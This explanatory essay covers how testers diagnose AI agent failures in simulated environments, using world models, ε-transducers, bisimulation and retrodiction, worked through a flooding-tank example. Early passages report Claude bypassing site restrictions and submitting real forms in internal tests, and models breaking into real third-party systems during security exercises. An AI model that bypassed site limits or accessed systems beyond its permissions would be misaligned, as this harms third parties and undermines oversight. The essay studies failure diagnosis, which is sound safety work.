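# Why diagnosing agent failures may require environment history that prediction discards

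## What is being asked when an agent fails in a simulated environment?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly acts on an environment and gets an observation back after each action. For example, a robot moves its arm and gets a new camera image, or a language model types a command and gets text back from the terminal. Developers usually run an agent in a simulated environment before giving it access to real machines, accounts or people, and they look for runs that end badly. Someone then has to work out why a run ended badly and whether the agent had anything to do with it. That diagnosis depends on what the builders chose to keep in the simulator, and they have good reasons to keep very little.

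Safety is the obvious reason to simulate an agent's environment. In October 2026, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after its Claude model had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Simulated copies of websites and applications let an agent make such mistakes without risk to anyone's accounts or assets, a benefit that *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) stresses for agents that operate computers. *False Prophets* (2026) adds that real environments are often expensive to set up and slow to reset, and that some actions in them are irreversible. Some recent simulators replace the computer with a model that takes the agent's shell command and predicts the text a real terminal would have printed. *Quo Vadis, World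 Modeling?* (2026) describes the general arrangement as a proxy between agent and world that returns feedback more cheaply and under better control than the real environment.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, tested agents that park a car, keep a humanoid figure upright and drive round a track. One test in the simulator can take tens of seconds, and there are far too many starting configurations to try them all. So they trained a faster model on the logs of the agent's own training and used it to play out imagined episodes from each candidate configuration. They then ran only fifty candidates per search in the real simulator. On average, 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 of the fifty were new failures on the three tasks, against 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best rival method (the humanoid difference is not statistically significant). For each configuration, the search uses only a score for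 how likely the run is to fail, which is enough to decide what to test next but doesn't explain why a run failed.

### What the agent can observe

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, posed the general problem behind such economies: how far can a tester shrink a simulator without any agent being able to tell? The title, from April 2025, alludes to the old thought experiment in which a computer feeds plausible signals to a brain in a vat, and the brain may have no way of finding out. Their own illustration is a simple robot. One could in principle test it in a simulation of the whole planet down to the quantum level, but the robot cannot reach most of the planet and quantum effects make no difference to it. All that matters from the robot's position is which actions it can take, which outcomes it can receive, and how the outcomes depend statistically on the actions. A simulator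 that gets these right is as good as the full one, however clever the agent. The argument assumes nothing about the agent's design, so one simulator serves for every agent with the same actions and outcomes. (The model in *DreamTest* also imitates the choices of the particular agent under test, so it serves for that agent only.)

The statistical dependence of outcomes on actions is what Rosas and colleagues call the **interface**. Write a₀, a₁, … for the actions and y₀, y₁, … for the outcomes. The interface is then the collection of probabilities

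p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ)

for runs of every length. Actions later than step t do not appear on the right-hand side, because they cannot affect outcomes that have already occurred. An agent may experiment for as long as it likes and will learn nothing about its environment from outside beyond these probabilities.

Writing the interface out as a table is impractical for running tests, because even two possible actions and two possible outcomes give about a million different ten-step sequences. A **world model** is a process with internal states s₀, s₁, … that generates the interface. Rosas and colleagues require that the outcome at each step depend only on the current state and action, so that nothing earlier improves on p(yₜ | sₜ, aₜ), and that future actions not affect past states. Other authors use the term for latent models that help an agent plan, for video generators and for platforms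 that produce interactive scenes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) places all of these on the environment's side of the loop. Here, "world model" always means the tester's simulator, not any picture the agent may have formed of its surroundings.

A **transducer** is a world model that a computer can run one step at a time. It takes an action, emits an outcome and moves to a new state, and for this it uses only the current state and the current action. A single set of probabilities κ(y, s′ | a, s) describes the move: the chance of outcome y and next state s′, given action a in state s. Multiplying these along a run gives

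p(y₀, …, yₜ, s₀, …, sₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ) = p(s₀) × κ(y₀, s₁ | a₀, s₀) × … × κ(yₜ, sₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ)

and adding up over all possible sequences of states gives back the interface. Restricting attention to transducers costs nothing in generality. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, a follow-up to *AI in a vat*, prove that a collection of such probabilities respects the order of time exactly when some transducer generates it. One way to build the transducer always works, if wastefully: let the state be the complete history of actions and outcomes.

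The same interface usually has many transducers of very different sizes. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot that can shuffle a deck of cards or move the top card to the back, and sees only the colour of the top card. A simulator that tracks the exact order of thirteen cards needs 13! states, about six billion. Rosas and colleagues instead count the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. That is slightly too few, because the order of the colours also matters once the robot has seen the whole deck, but even the full sequence of colours since the shuffle takes fewer than 2¹⁴ states. The robot cannot distinguish a simulator that tracks this sequence from the one that tracks every card, but a tester who later wants to know where the queen of hearts was needs the larger one.

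### A tank that floods

A reader can check an even smaller example by hand. A tank starts dry. At each step the agent either opens a valve or keeps it shut. The pump fails with chance 0.1 whatever the agent does, and a pump failure floods the tank. An open valve floods it with chance 0.3, independently of the pump. Once flooded, the tank stays flooded, and an alarm sounds from that step on. The agent observes only the alarm.

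With the valve open, the tank stays dry only if the pump holds and the valve does no harm, which has chance 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The chance of flooding in that step is therefore 0.37. With the valve shut, only the pump can flood the tank, and the chance is 0.10. Two states, dry and flooded, are enough for a transducer:

| Tank before the step | Valve | Dry afterwards, no alarm | Flooded afterwards, alarm |
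|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Open | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Dry | Shut | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Flooded | Open or shut | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives the interface. Suppose the agent opens the valve at the first step and keeps it shut at the second. The alarm sounds from the first step with probability 0.37, from the second with probability 0.63 × 0.10 = 0.063, and not at all with probability 0.63 × 0.90 = 0.567.

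Two quantities from information theory measure what a simulator keeps. The **entropy** of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about it in bits. For whether a dry tank floods in a step, the entropy is 0.95 bits with the valve open and 0.47 bits with it shut. The **mutual information** of two variables, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is how much knowing one reduces the average uncertainty about the other, in bits. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide about the valve, its choice gives only about 0.08 bits of information about whether a dry tank floods in that step, because most steps end dry whether the valve is open or shut.

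Mutual information also has a conditional form, I(X; Y | Z), which counts only what X adds about Y for somebody who already knows Z. Every transducer satisfies

I(past; future outcomes | current state, future actions) = 0.

The two states of the tank are enough for prediction in the sense that, given the current state and future actions, knowing the past does not improve the forecast.

### Three questions about one run

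Suppose a run ends with the alarm sounding. A tester can ask what will happen next, or what would probably happen if the agent faced the same task again. These are questions of **prediction**, and the tester can answer them from the table. The table also supports the general causal claim that opening the valve of a dry tank raises the chance of a flood in that step by 27 percentage points.

The tester can also ask what probably happened earlier. Inferring earlier states or events from later ones is called **retrodiction**. Suppose the agent opened the valve at the first step and kept it shut at the second, and nobody checked the alarm until the end. The tank could have flooded at either step, with probabilities 0.37 and 0.063. Given that it did flood, the probability that it flooded at the first step is 0.37 / 0.433, or about 85 per cent. Calculating this requires the same table and a record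 of the actions.

Most people who ask "why did it flood?" want to know what made the difference in this run, which is a question of **causal attribution**. Suppose the alarm began at the first step, with the valve open. Would the tank have stayed dry if the agent had kept the valve shut? It would have if the pump kept working, but if the pump failed at that same step, the tank would have flooded anyway. The 27 points can't settle this because they describe the effect of valves in general, and the 85 per cent can't because it concerns when the flood happened and doesn't account for the pump. An answer requires the state of the pump in this run, or at least a probability for it.

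In practice investigators ask what an agent did, how often models would do it again, and what caused it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real third-party systems during security exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. The investigators read the transcripts to reconstruct what the models had done and on what evidence. They built simulated versions of the situation to see how often newer models would behave the same way. To test what had caused particular actions, they edited a transcript at a chosen point, for instance by adding evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue from there. They concede that their insertions and simulated replies could not perfectly reproduce the original environments. The causal test depends most on accurate reproduction, because it compares what happened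 with what would have happened in the same surroundings.

### Perfect for prediction, useless for blame

A simulator can be flawless for the first of these questions and still lack the information needed to answer the others. A slightly richer simulator of the tank shows this. It splits the flooded state into three, according to whether the pump alone, the valve alone or both caused the flood. In a step with the valve open, a dry tank moves to these states with probabilities 0.07, 0.27 and 0.03, which add up to the old 0.37. The alarm behaves exactly as before, so the interface is unchanged and no agent could tell the four-state simulator from the two-state one. The two extra states don't improve prediction, so a tester who needs only prediction and wants a small simulator should merge the three flooded states.

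After the merger, the state still contains all the information relevant to predicting the future. But when a flood occurs at the first step with the valve open, the state leaves about 1.08 bits of uncertainty about which of the three causes produced it.

Keeping a log of actions and outcomes while running the small simulator would show exactly when the flood happened, so the inference that gave 85 per cent would be unnecessary. But the log couldn't show whether the pump failed, because the two-state simulator has no separate event in which the pump fails or holds. It makes a single random draw, flood or no flood, with chance 0.37, so the run contains no fact about the pump to record.

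Because the agent cannot tell the two simulators apart, there is good reason to think it will behave the same way in both. That justifies compressing the simulator to predict behavior, but it doesn't show that a tester outside the simulation can learn the same things from both when diagnosing a failure. This is easy to miss because the case for compression is based only on what the agent can distinguish.

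Rosas and colleagues recognize that testers want more than efficiency, and they argue that no single world model can be best for every purpose. Besides small size, they consider two kinds of interpretability. *Forward* interpretability concerns what an agent could learn to predict through its interface. For this they recommend the ε-transducer, the smallest model whose state depends only on past actions and outcomes. *Reverse* interpretability concerns models that a tester can run backwards in time, from a good or bad outcome towards its origins and tipping points. Not every transducer can be run this way. Both kinds of interpretability are properties of the simulator, whereas in work on neural networks the word usually means examining an agent's internal activations. A tester who knows what an agent could learn through its interface may then look for it inside the agent's network, but the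 theory doesn't require access to the network.

The abstract of *AI in a vat* describes models that "allow tracking causes of undesirable outcomes". The paper's reverse calculation produces a probability distribution over earlier states and outcomes, given the agent's actions and the bad state at the end. This is retrodiction, and it can be very useful because a tester can learn which situations tend to come before a disaster and steer later tests towards them. But the distribution covers only what the simulator contains. For the two-state tank, it gives a probability for each step at which the flood may have begun, but it does not include the pump.

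## What does the smallest predictive simulator throw away?

Merging the three flooded states removed the pump from the tank's simulator. The general effect of such compression is easier to see by starting from a wasteful transducer, whose state is the complete history of actions and outcomes. Rosas and colleagues liken it to Funes, the Jorge Luis Borges character who cannot forget anything. This transducer needs a separate state for every possible history. Once the tank's alarm starts it never stops, so ten steps allow eleven outcome sequences (the alarm starts at one of the ten steps or not at all) and 2¹⁰ sequences of valve settings. Together these give 11,264 possible histories, although two states are enough to simulate the tank.

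### Merging histories

Most of these histories differ in ways that have no bearing on what comes next. The rule for compressing Funes is to merge two histories h and h′ when

p(future outcomes | h, future actions) = p(future outcomes | h′, future actions)

for every sequence of future actions, however long. The resulting classes of histories are the **predictive states**. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, developed this rule for systems that receive inputs. Their field, computational mechanics, studies how much memory a process needs. It calls the classes "causal states", although the rule compares only forecasts and involves no claim about causes. The future actions have to appear on both sides. Otherwise the forecasts would depend on how some particular agent was going to act, and a simulator that suited one agent might fail for another.

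In the tank, all histories without an alarm give the same forecast for any given future valve settings. All histories with an alarm give the forecast that the alarm will keep sounding. The 11,264 histories therefore fall into two classes, which correspond to dry and flooded. The rule finds these classes from the interface, without any description of a tank.

The simulator also needs a rule for moving from one class to the next. Suppose h and h′ are in the same class, and after each of them the agent takes action a and observes outcome y. The probability of y was the same after both histories, and so was the probability of y followed by any particular later outcomes. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the forecast after y, so the forecasts still match and the lengthened histories are again in the same class. The current class, the action and the outcome therefore determine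 the next class, and only the outcome is random. The classes and this rule together form the **ε-transducer** (for a process without actions, the ε-machine). An observer who knows its state at one step can track it from then on by watching the actions and outcomes.

Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the predictive states forecast as well as the full history does, and that no other way of sorting histories forecasts as well with less memory, however the agent acts. If another scheme put histories with different forecasts into one class, the forecast from that class would be an average of theirs, which always leaves more uncertainty than the separate forecasts do. A scheme that forecasts equally well can therefore only split the predictive states into smaller classes, which never lowers the entropy. If its entropy equals that of the predictive states for every way of acting, its classes are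 the same as the predictive states except for their labels.

### Merging the states of an existing simulator

Testers will often want to shrink a simulator that already has states of its own, like the four-state tank. **Bisimulation** does this by merging states with identical future behavior into classes. Two states belong to the same class if, for every action, they give the same probability to each combination of outcome and next class. This definition refers to the classes it defines, but a tester can apply it by proposing a grouping and checking whether it satisfies the condition.

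For the tank, the dry state forms one group and the three flooded states form another. From each flooded state, whether the valve is open or shut, the alarm sounds with probability 1 and the next state is also flooded, so the grouping passes. The dry state can't join the flooded group because the alarm may not sound when the tank is dry.

The condition needs to cover combinations of outcomes and next classes. Rosas and colleagues' published definition compares the two separately, though their proof uses the stronger, combined condition. Suppose two states each sound an alarm half the time and flood a tank half the time. In the first, the alarm sounds only when the tank floods, and in the second, only when it stays dry. Comparing alarms and floods separately would show no difference between the states, yet an agent that hears the alarm should expect a flood in the first state and a dry tank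 in the second.

Merging states leads to the same result as merging histories for a large family of simulators. Rosas and colleagues call a world model **predictive** if

I(current state; future outcomes | history, future actions) = 0,

that is, if its state adds nothing to the forecast for somebody who already has the history. They prove that every predictive world model that runs as a transducer reduces by bisimulation to the ε-transducer.

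If the simulator might be in state s after history h, then s gives the same forecast as h, because in a transducer s alone gives the same forecast as s and h together, and in a predictive model s and h together give the same forecast as h alone. Merging all states whose forecasts agree therefore leaves one state for each predictive state. This merger is a bisimulation because, by the division argument above, the current class, the action and the outcome fix the next class.

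The history need not determine the simulator's state. One step in the published proof would require it to, but the result holds without that requirement. For example, the four-state tank is predictive even though it may be in any of three states after an alarm in the first step with the valve open.

### What the tank loses

For a flood in the first step with the valve open, the valve alone was responsible with probability 0.27 / 0.37, or about 0.73. The pump alone has probability 0.19, and both together 0.08. The entropy of these three possibilities is

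0.73 × log₂(1/0.73) + 0.19 × log₂(1/0.19) + 0.08 × log₂(1/0.08) ≈ 1.08 bits.

The merger deletes these 1.08 bits, but a tester with a log of the valve settings loses nothing, because if the valve was shut, only the pump can have flooded the tank.

The two-state simulator also doesn't record when the flood happened, but that information is lost in a different merger. The four-state tank doesn't record it either, because "flooded by the valve" is the same state whether the flood came at step one or step nine. Funes does, because its history includes the step at which the alarm started. But Funes lacks the cause of the flood, because it keeps everything that passed through the interface but nothing else, and the agent never observes the pump.

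| Simulator | States needed after ten steps | Does the state show when the tank flooded? | Does the state show what flooded it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funes | 11,264 | Yes | Only if the valve was shut at that step |
| Four-state tank | 4 | No | Yes |
| ε-transducer | 2 | No | No |

The two losses can add up. Suppose the agent opens the valve at the first step and shuts it at the second, and the tester has the valve settings but only the final state, which is flooded. The flood has four possible explanations: the valve alone at the first step (probability 0.62), the pump alone at the first step (0.16), both at the first step (0.07), or the pump at the second step (0.15). The tester's uncertainty is about 1.52 bits, with 0.60 bits about when the flood happened and 0.92 bits about what caused it.

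A tester who runs the ε-transducer and saves every action and outcome has recreated Funes. This recovers when the flood happened but not what caused it.

### Why this is not a defect

By design, the method discards only information that cannot improve a forecast. Given the predictive state and the future actions, past and future outcomes are independent. Learning that the alarm began at step three, or that the pump failed, therefore cannot improve any forecast for the flooded tank. If it could, the flooded histories or states would not all have had the same forecast, and the rules would have kept them separate.

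Barnett and Crutchfield call "only prediction matters" the fundamental assumption of computational mechanics. But the best model depends on its purpose. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) observe in *Taxonomy of Prediction* that optimal prediction and optimal retrodiction generally need different models, even for fairly simple processes.

The assumption removes causes only when they make no difference to later outcomes, which depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the tank also had a drain button, which empties the tank if the valve alone flooded it and does nothing if the pump failed. "Flooded by the valve" would then behave differently from the other two flooded states, and bisimulation would leave three states: dry, flooded but drainable, and permanently flooded.

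This three-state simulator would not be predictive, however, because its state determines whether the button will work, which the history does not determine. The ε-transducer for the same tank would contain only what an agent could have worked out from the history. After an alarm in the first step with the valve open, its state would be "flooded, and the button will work with probability 0.73". If the valve had been shut, the probability would be zero. The state would reflect what had happened to the pump only after the agent had pressed the button.

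The 0.73 comes from a **belief state**, a probability distribution over a simulator's hidden states, given the history. Rosas and colleagues show that beliefs can serve as the states of a new simulator with the same interface, which uses Bayes' rule to update its belief after each action and outcome. Planning methods for agents that cannot observe their whole environment use the same construction. The new simulator is predictive because a belief depends only on the history. However, it may be larger than necessary, since different beliefs can give the same forecast.

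In the original tank, which has no drain button, a flood in the first step leaves the three causes with probabilities 0.73, 0.19 and 0.08 if the valve was open, and makes the pump the certain cause if the valve was shut. A tester would want to distinguish these two beliefs. But the alarm keeps sounding in both cases, so bisimulation merges them and discards even the probabilities of the causes.

### Smaller still

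The ε-transducer is the smallest predictive simulator, but a non-predictive simulator can be smaller. Barnett and Crutchfield give an example with two states, A and B, that receives a binary digit and returns a binary digit at each step. In state A, it returns the digit it received, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B, it either returns the digit it received and stays in B, or returns the opposite digit and moves to A, also with equal probability.

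An observer who sees a flipped digit can infer that the machine is now in A. After n unflipped digits in a row, the chance that it is in B has risen to n/(n + 1), so the chance that the next digit will be flipped is n/(2n + 2). Because this number is different for every n, the ε-transducer needs infinitely many states to reproduce what two hidden states can do (though their entropy is finite, about 2.71 bits compared with 1 bit for the two-state version). The two-state version is smaller, and it also records which state the machine is in, which the observer usually cannot work out. The requirement that the state be predictive and minimal removes such hidden facts, so a simulator without that requirement can be small and still be useful for diagnosis.

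*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes such systems more compactly. A system can be written as a table with a row for every history and a column for every **test**, meaning a sequence of future actions together with the outcomes that would count as success. Each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history. Two histories share a predictive state when their rows are identical, so the ε-transducer has one state for each distinct row. Singh and colleagues instead choose a few core tests and use their probabilities as the state. Every other column is a fixed weighted sum of the core tests' columns.

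Two core tests are enough for the tank: "shut the valve and hear the alarm" and "shut the valve and hear nothing". Their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90 when the tank is dry, and 1 and 0 when it is flooded. The chance of an alarm with the valve open is the first probability plus 0.3 times the second, which gives 0.37 for the dry tank and 1 for the flooded one. The state is this pair of probabilities, so it consists entirely of predictions about actions an agent could try.

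The number of core tests equals the rank of the table, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The rank never exceeds the number of states in an ordinary transducer with the same interface. Two tests therefore suffice for the digit-flipping machine, although its table has infinitely many different rows. The tank's table also has rank two, so a transducer needs at least two states to reproduce the tank's interface.

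Sometimes the rank is lower than the number of states in any ordinary transducer. Suppose an agent sets two valves, each open or shut, and can later inspect only one of them, after which both close. The four settings give four different forecasts, so bisimulation can't merge any of them. Nor can an ordinary simulator replace one setting by a random choice among the other three, because this would leave doubt about at least one valve. But the forecasts satisfy

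both open = only the first open + only the second open − both shut.

Three states are enough if we allow "both open" to count as a mixture of them with weights 1, 1 and −1. For example, the mixture gives the chance of finding the first valve open as 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which is correct.

Rosas and colleagues call a simulator that allows such weights a **generalised transducer**. It still computes the probability of an outcome sequence by multiplying one matrix per step, but the matrices may have negative entries. Standard linear algebra can always reduce a finite generalised transducer to its minimum size, whereas Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest ordinary transducer. There is no limit to how much smaller the generalised model can be. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) discusses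 an example without actions, called the Moon process. It has a three-dimensional model of this kind but no ordinary hidden-state model with finitely many states.

The numbers in a generalised transducer's state can include negative values such as −1, so they are not the probabilities that the environment is in one condition or another, and a tester cannot use them to sample a hidden state. The probabilities of the outcomes are still between 0 and 1, so the tester can sample an outcome at each step, then multiply the state by the matrix for that action and outcome and rescale it. An agent run in such a simulator will notice nothing unusual, but the run has no sequence of hidden states behind it. In the four-state tank, a tester can go to the step where the alarm began and read "flooded by the valve". With a generalised transducer, the tester can inspect only the log of actions and outcomes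 and the forecast at each step.

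## Does inferring the past take more memory than predicting the future?

Merging histories with equal forecasts gives the smallest memory for an observer who reads outcomes in the order they occur. A tester who starts from a bad outcome works in the opposite direction, from later outcomes to earlier ones, and may need to remember different things. Computational mechanics has exact results on this for processes without actions. (An agent's actions add a complication of their own.)

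The results also assume that the process is **stationary**, meaning that any given block of outcomes has the same probability at every time. The original tank isn't stationary because its floods are permanent. The condition does hold for a modified tank that has no valve, floods with probability 1/2 at each step when dry, and drains with probability 1/2 when flooded. After each step, a display shows "dry", "new flood" or "still flooded". *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues, 2011) gives the same example with different labels.

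### Reading the display forwards and backwards

S⁺ denotes the predictive state. If the display last showed "new flood" or "still flooded", the tank is wet, and the next display will be "dry" or "still flooded" with equal probability. If it last showed "dry", the next display will be "dry" or "new flood" with equal probability. The tank therefore has two predictive states, wet and dry. These states and the rule for moving between them form the **forward ε-machine**.

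A **retrodictive state**, written S⁻, is a class of futures that imply the same probabilities for the past. The **reverse ε-machine** consists of these states and the rule for moving between them as an observer reads the outcomes from last to first. For the tank, the first display of the future settles which class the future belongs to:

| Later display | Chance that the display before it was "dry" | "New flood" | "Still flooded" |
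|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| New flood | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Still flooded | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three rows differ, so there are three retrodictive states. Whether a flood is new doesn't affect predictions of the next display, because a wet tank behaves the same either way, but it matters for inferring the past, because the tank must have been dry just before a new flood.

The statistical complexities C⁺ = H(S⁺) and C⁻ = H(S⁻) measure the memory that the two machines need. The tank is wet half the time, so C⁺ is 1 bit. The three retrodictive states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so C⁻ is 1.5 bits.

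Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009), in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, prove that a stationary process is equally predictable in both directions, so the extra half bit doesn't make the guesses more accurate. They measure predictability by the **entropy rate**, the average uncertainty about the next outcome given all the earlier ones. Write H(L) for the entropy of a block of L outcomes. Given the rest of the block, the uncertainty about its last outcome is H(L) − H(L − 1). The uncertainty about its first outcome is the same, because all blocks of length L − 1 have the same entropy in a stationary process. As L grows, these two uncertainties approach the forward and reverse entropy rates, respectively, so the two rates are equal.

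In the tank, the next display is always one of two equally likely values, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The uncertainty about the previous display is 1.5 bits if the current one is "dry", zero if it is "new flood" and 1 bit if it is "still flooded". The average is 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 1 bit.

A tester can calculate the reverse machine from the forward one in two steps. First, the tester reverses each transition with Bayes' rule. The chance that the process came from state r, given that it is now in r′, is the chance of moving from r to r′, multiplied by how common r is and divided by how common r′ is. The reversed machine produces the right sequences, but its states are usually unsuitable as a memory for somebody reading backwards. In the tank, for example, reading "dry" doesn't show whether the tank was wet or dry before that step. So the tester then keeps a belief about the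 forward state and updates it with each earlier outcome. After reading "new flood", the tester is certain that the tank had been dry. After "still flooded", the tester is certain that it had been wet, and after "dry", the two are equally likely. These three beliefs correspond to the three retrodictive states.

### What the past and the future share

The **excess entropy**, E = I(past; future), is the information that all earlier outcomes give about all later ones. Because mutual information is symmetric, it is also the information that later outcomes give about earlier ones. The central theorem of the 2009 paper is that

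E = I(S⁺; S⁻).

The predictive state S⁺ keeps everything in the past that bears on the future, so replacing the past with S⁺ leaves the mutual information with the future unchanged, and E = I(S⁺; future). The retrodictive state S⁻ likewise keeps everything in the future that bears on the past. Since S⁺ depends only on the past, replacing the future with S⁻ also leaves the mutual information unchanged.

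The theorem makes E easy to calculate for the tank. Before any step the tank is wet or dry, and in each case two displays are possible. This gives four equally likely combinations of S⁺ and S⁻, so their joint entropy is 2 bits. Since C⁺ + C⁻ is 2.5 bits, E, the information the two states share, is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 bits.

Ellison and colleagues combine the two machines into a **bidirectional machine**, whose state is the pair (S⁺, S⁻). Its memory is

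C^± = C⁺ + C⁻ − E,

because adding C⁺ and C⁻ counts the shared information twice. The tank's bidirectional machine needs 2 bits. A tester can't maintain its state during a live run, because S⁻ depends on outcomes that haven't happened yet. Somebody who knew that the pair was "wet now, and 'dry' comes next" would already know the next display. The pair is available only afterwards, to somebody with observations from both sides of the moment in question.

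The **crypticity** is the part of the pair that the two states don't share. It is H(S⁺ | S⁻) + H(S⁻ | S⁺), which equals C^± − E. For the tank it is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 bits. Jurgens and Crutchfield use the word for each direction separately, with a forward crypticity of C⁺ − E and a reverse crypticity of C⁻ − E.

Crypticity matters even when prediction and retrodiction take the same amount of memory. Consider a sequence of binary digits in which 0 is always followed by 1, while 1 is followed by either digit with equal probability. Its statistics are the same in both directions, so C⁺ and C⁻ are both 0.92 bits. But the predictive state is the most recent digit and the retrodictive state is the next digit. These states share only 0.25 bits, so a machine that both predicts and retrodicts needs 1.58 bits of memory.

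In another of the paper's examples, the 1s between any two 0s always come in even numbers, so a past that ends with an odd number of 1s requires a future that begins with an odd number of them. The state used to predict the future determines the state used to infer the past, and vice versa, so C⁺, C⁻, E and C^± are all 0.92 bits. An observer can switch between predicting the future and inferring the past at any point without losing information. In the first example, knowing the state for one direction leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the state for the other.

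### The random insertion process

Ellison and colleagues illustrate what they consider the typical case with a slightly larger example, the random insertion process. Each round begins with a coin toss. If the result is 1, the process outputs 11. If the result is 0, it outputs 0, then a second random digit, then 1. With fair coins, the output is a sequence of the units 11, 001 and 011.

There are three predictive states: the process is about to start a unit, about to insert a digit, or about to output the closing 1. There are four retrodictive states, which correspond to what remains of the current unit. A long enough stretch of output shows where the units begin and end. The following combinations are possible:

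| Predictive state | Rest of the unit, as later outputs show it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| About to start a unit | 11 | 0.2 |
| About to start a unit | 001 or 011 | 0.2 |
| About to insert a digit | 11 | 0.1 |
| About to insert a digit | 01 | 0.1 |
| About to output the closing 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The predictive states have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so C⁺ is 1.5219 bits. The retrodictive states have probabilities 0.3 (for "11", which appears in two rows), 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, so C⁻ is 1.8464 bits. The entropy of the five combinations gives C^± = 2.1219 bits, and therefore

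E = 1.5219 + 1.8464 − 2.1219 = 1.2464 bits.

The crypticity is 2.1219 − 1.2464 = 0.8755 bits. Part of it comes from the two rows with "11", because someone who sees only the later outputs can't tell whether these digits are a whole unit or the end of 011. The odds are two to one that they are a whole unit.

The paper defines **causal irreversibility** as C⁺ − C⁻, which is −0.3245 bits here. The negative value means that retrodiction takes more memory than prediction. Both the paper and *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009), the short letter that announced the results, print the value without its minus sign. As with "causal states", the term "causal irreversibility" doesn't imply anything about causes.

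### How large the difference can be

The survey in the 2011 paper suggests that symmetry is rare. Ellison and colleagues enumerated millions of small ε-machines with up to six states or six output symbols, in which every transition out of a state is equally likely, and found that over 98 per cent were irreversible. But this is a count of possible machines, and it doesn't show how often testers will meet irreversible processes or how much extra memory the difference would require.

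Sometimes a process needs infinitely many states in only one direction. The 2011 paper gives an example with two predictive states, A and B. In A, the process outputs 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and moves to B only on a 2. In B, it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and returns to A on a 0. Suppose an observer reading backwards sees a 0 preceded by a run of 1s. Because 1s are more common in B than in A, each additional 1 makes it more likely that the process had been in B. The odds for what came before the run depend on its length, so each length needs its own retrodictive state. The average memory is still only 1.59 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for prediction, because long runs are rare.

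Thompson, Garner and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Asymmetry in a Quantum World*, show that the difference in bits can also grow without limit. Their example is a process with n coins, each with a different bias. At every odd step, the process picks a coin at random and outputs its number. At every even step, it tosses that coin and outputs the result. (A stationary version must be equally likely to begin with either kind of step.) To predict the toss, an observer has to remember which coin was picked, so C⁺ = 1 + ½ log₂ n. With 1,024 coins this is 6 bits, and each doubling of the number of coins adds half a bit. An observer working backwards only has to remember whether the toss was heads or tails to give the best odds on which coin produced it. Three retrodictive states are enough for any number of coins, so C⁻ never exceeds log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

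Here prediction takes more memory than retrodiction. Reversing the order of the outcomes exchanges C⁺ and C⁻, so for other processes retrodiction takes more, by an arbitrarily large amount. Thompson and colleagues also prove that C⁺, C⁻ and E are all equal if the past fully determines the future, so the difference requires randomness.

### Quantum memory

Their paper is mainly about whether the difference remains when a model may use quantum memory. A classical memory has to keep its states fully distinguishable, but a quantum memory can store them as overlapping quantum states, which no measurement can reliably tell apart. This overlap reduces the memory's entropy.

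The test case, the **heralding coin**, generalises the modified tank. A coin in a box turns over with one probability when it shows heads and another when it shows tails, and the output marks the first tails after heads with a special symbol. When both probabilities are 1/2, the process is the same as the tank's display. In that case, the classical models need 1 bit for prediction and 1.5 bits for retrodiction, while the best quantum models need 0.81 bits for each. The best quantum models need equal memory in both directions whatever the probabilities.

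For processes in general they prove a weaker result:

max(C_q⁺, C_q⁻) ≤ min(C⁺, C⁻),

where C_q⁺ and C_q⁻ are the memories that the best quantum models need. A quantum model working in its worse direction thus never needs more memory than a classical model working in its better one. For the process with n coins, a single three-level quantum system is enough in either direction, however large n is. The theorem doesn't show that the two quantum requirements are always equal, and the paper leaves open whether they can ever differ.

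Quantum memory changes how much storage an observer needs, but not what the observer can infer. E depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so later observations of the tank still give half a bit of information about the past.

A later paper, *Causal Asymmetry of Classical and Quantum Autonomous Agents* (Kechrimparis, Gu and Kwon, 2023), uses similar language for a different comparison. It compares the memory an agent needs to convert one process into another with the memory it needs for the opposite conversion. Turning the sequence 01230123… into 0101… takes no memory, because the agent only has to report whether each number is odd. Turning 0101… into 01230123… takes one bit. The paper shows that quantum memory can reverse which conversion needs less memory. But time runs forwards in both conversions and only the input and output are swapped, so the result doesn't show that quantum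 memory can reverse the difference between prediction and retrodiction.

### What a tester can infer from this

C⁻ measures the working memory of an observer who reads outcomes backwards and gives the best possible odds on each earlier one. This can be much less than the information an investigator must save to explain a failure. In the process with 1,024 coins, C⁻ is below 1.6 bits, but identifying the coin behind a particular toss takes 10 bits, and the result of the toss supplies at most one of them. C⁻ is small because later outcomes give so little information about which coin was tossed, so an investigator who needs to identify the coin must have recorded its number.

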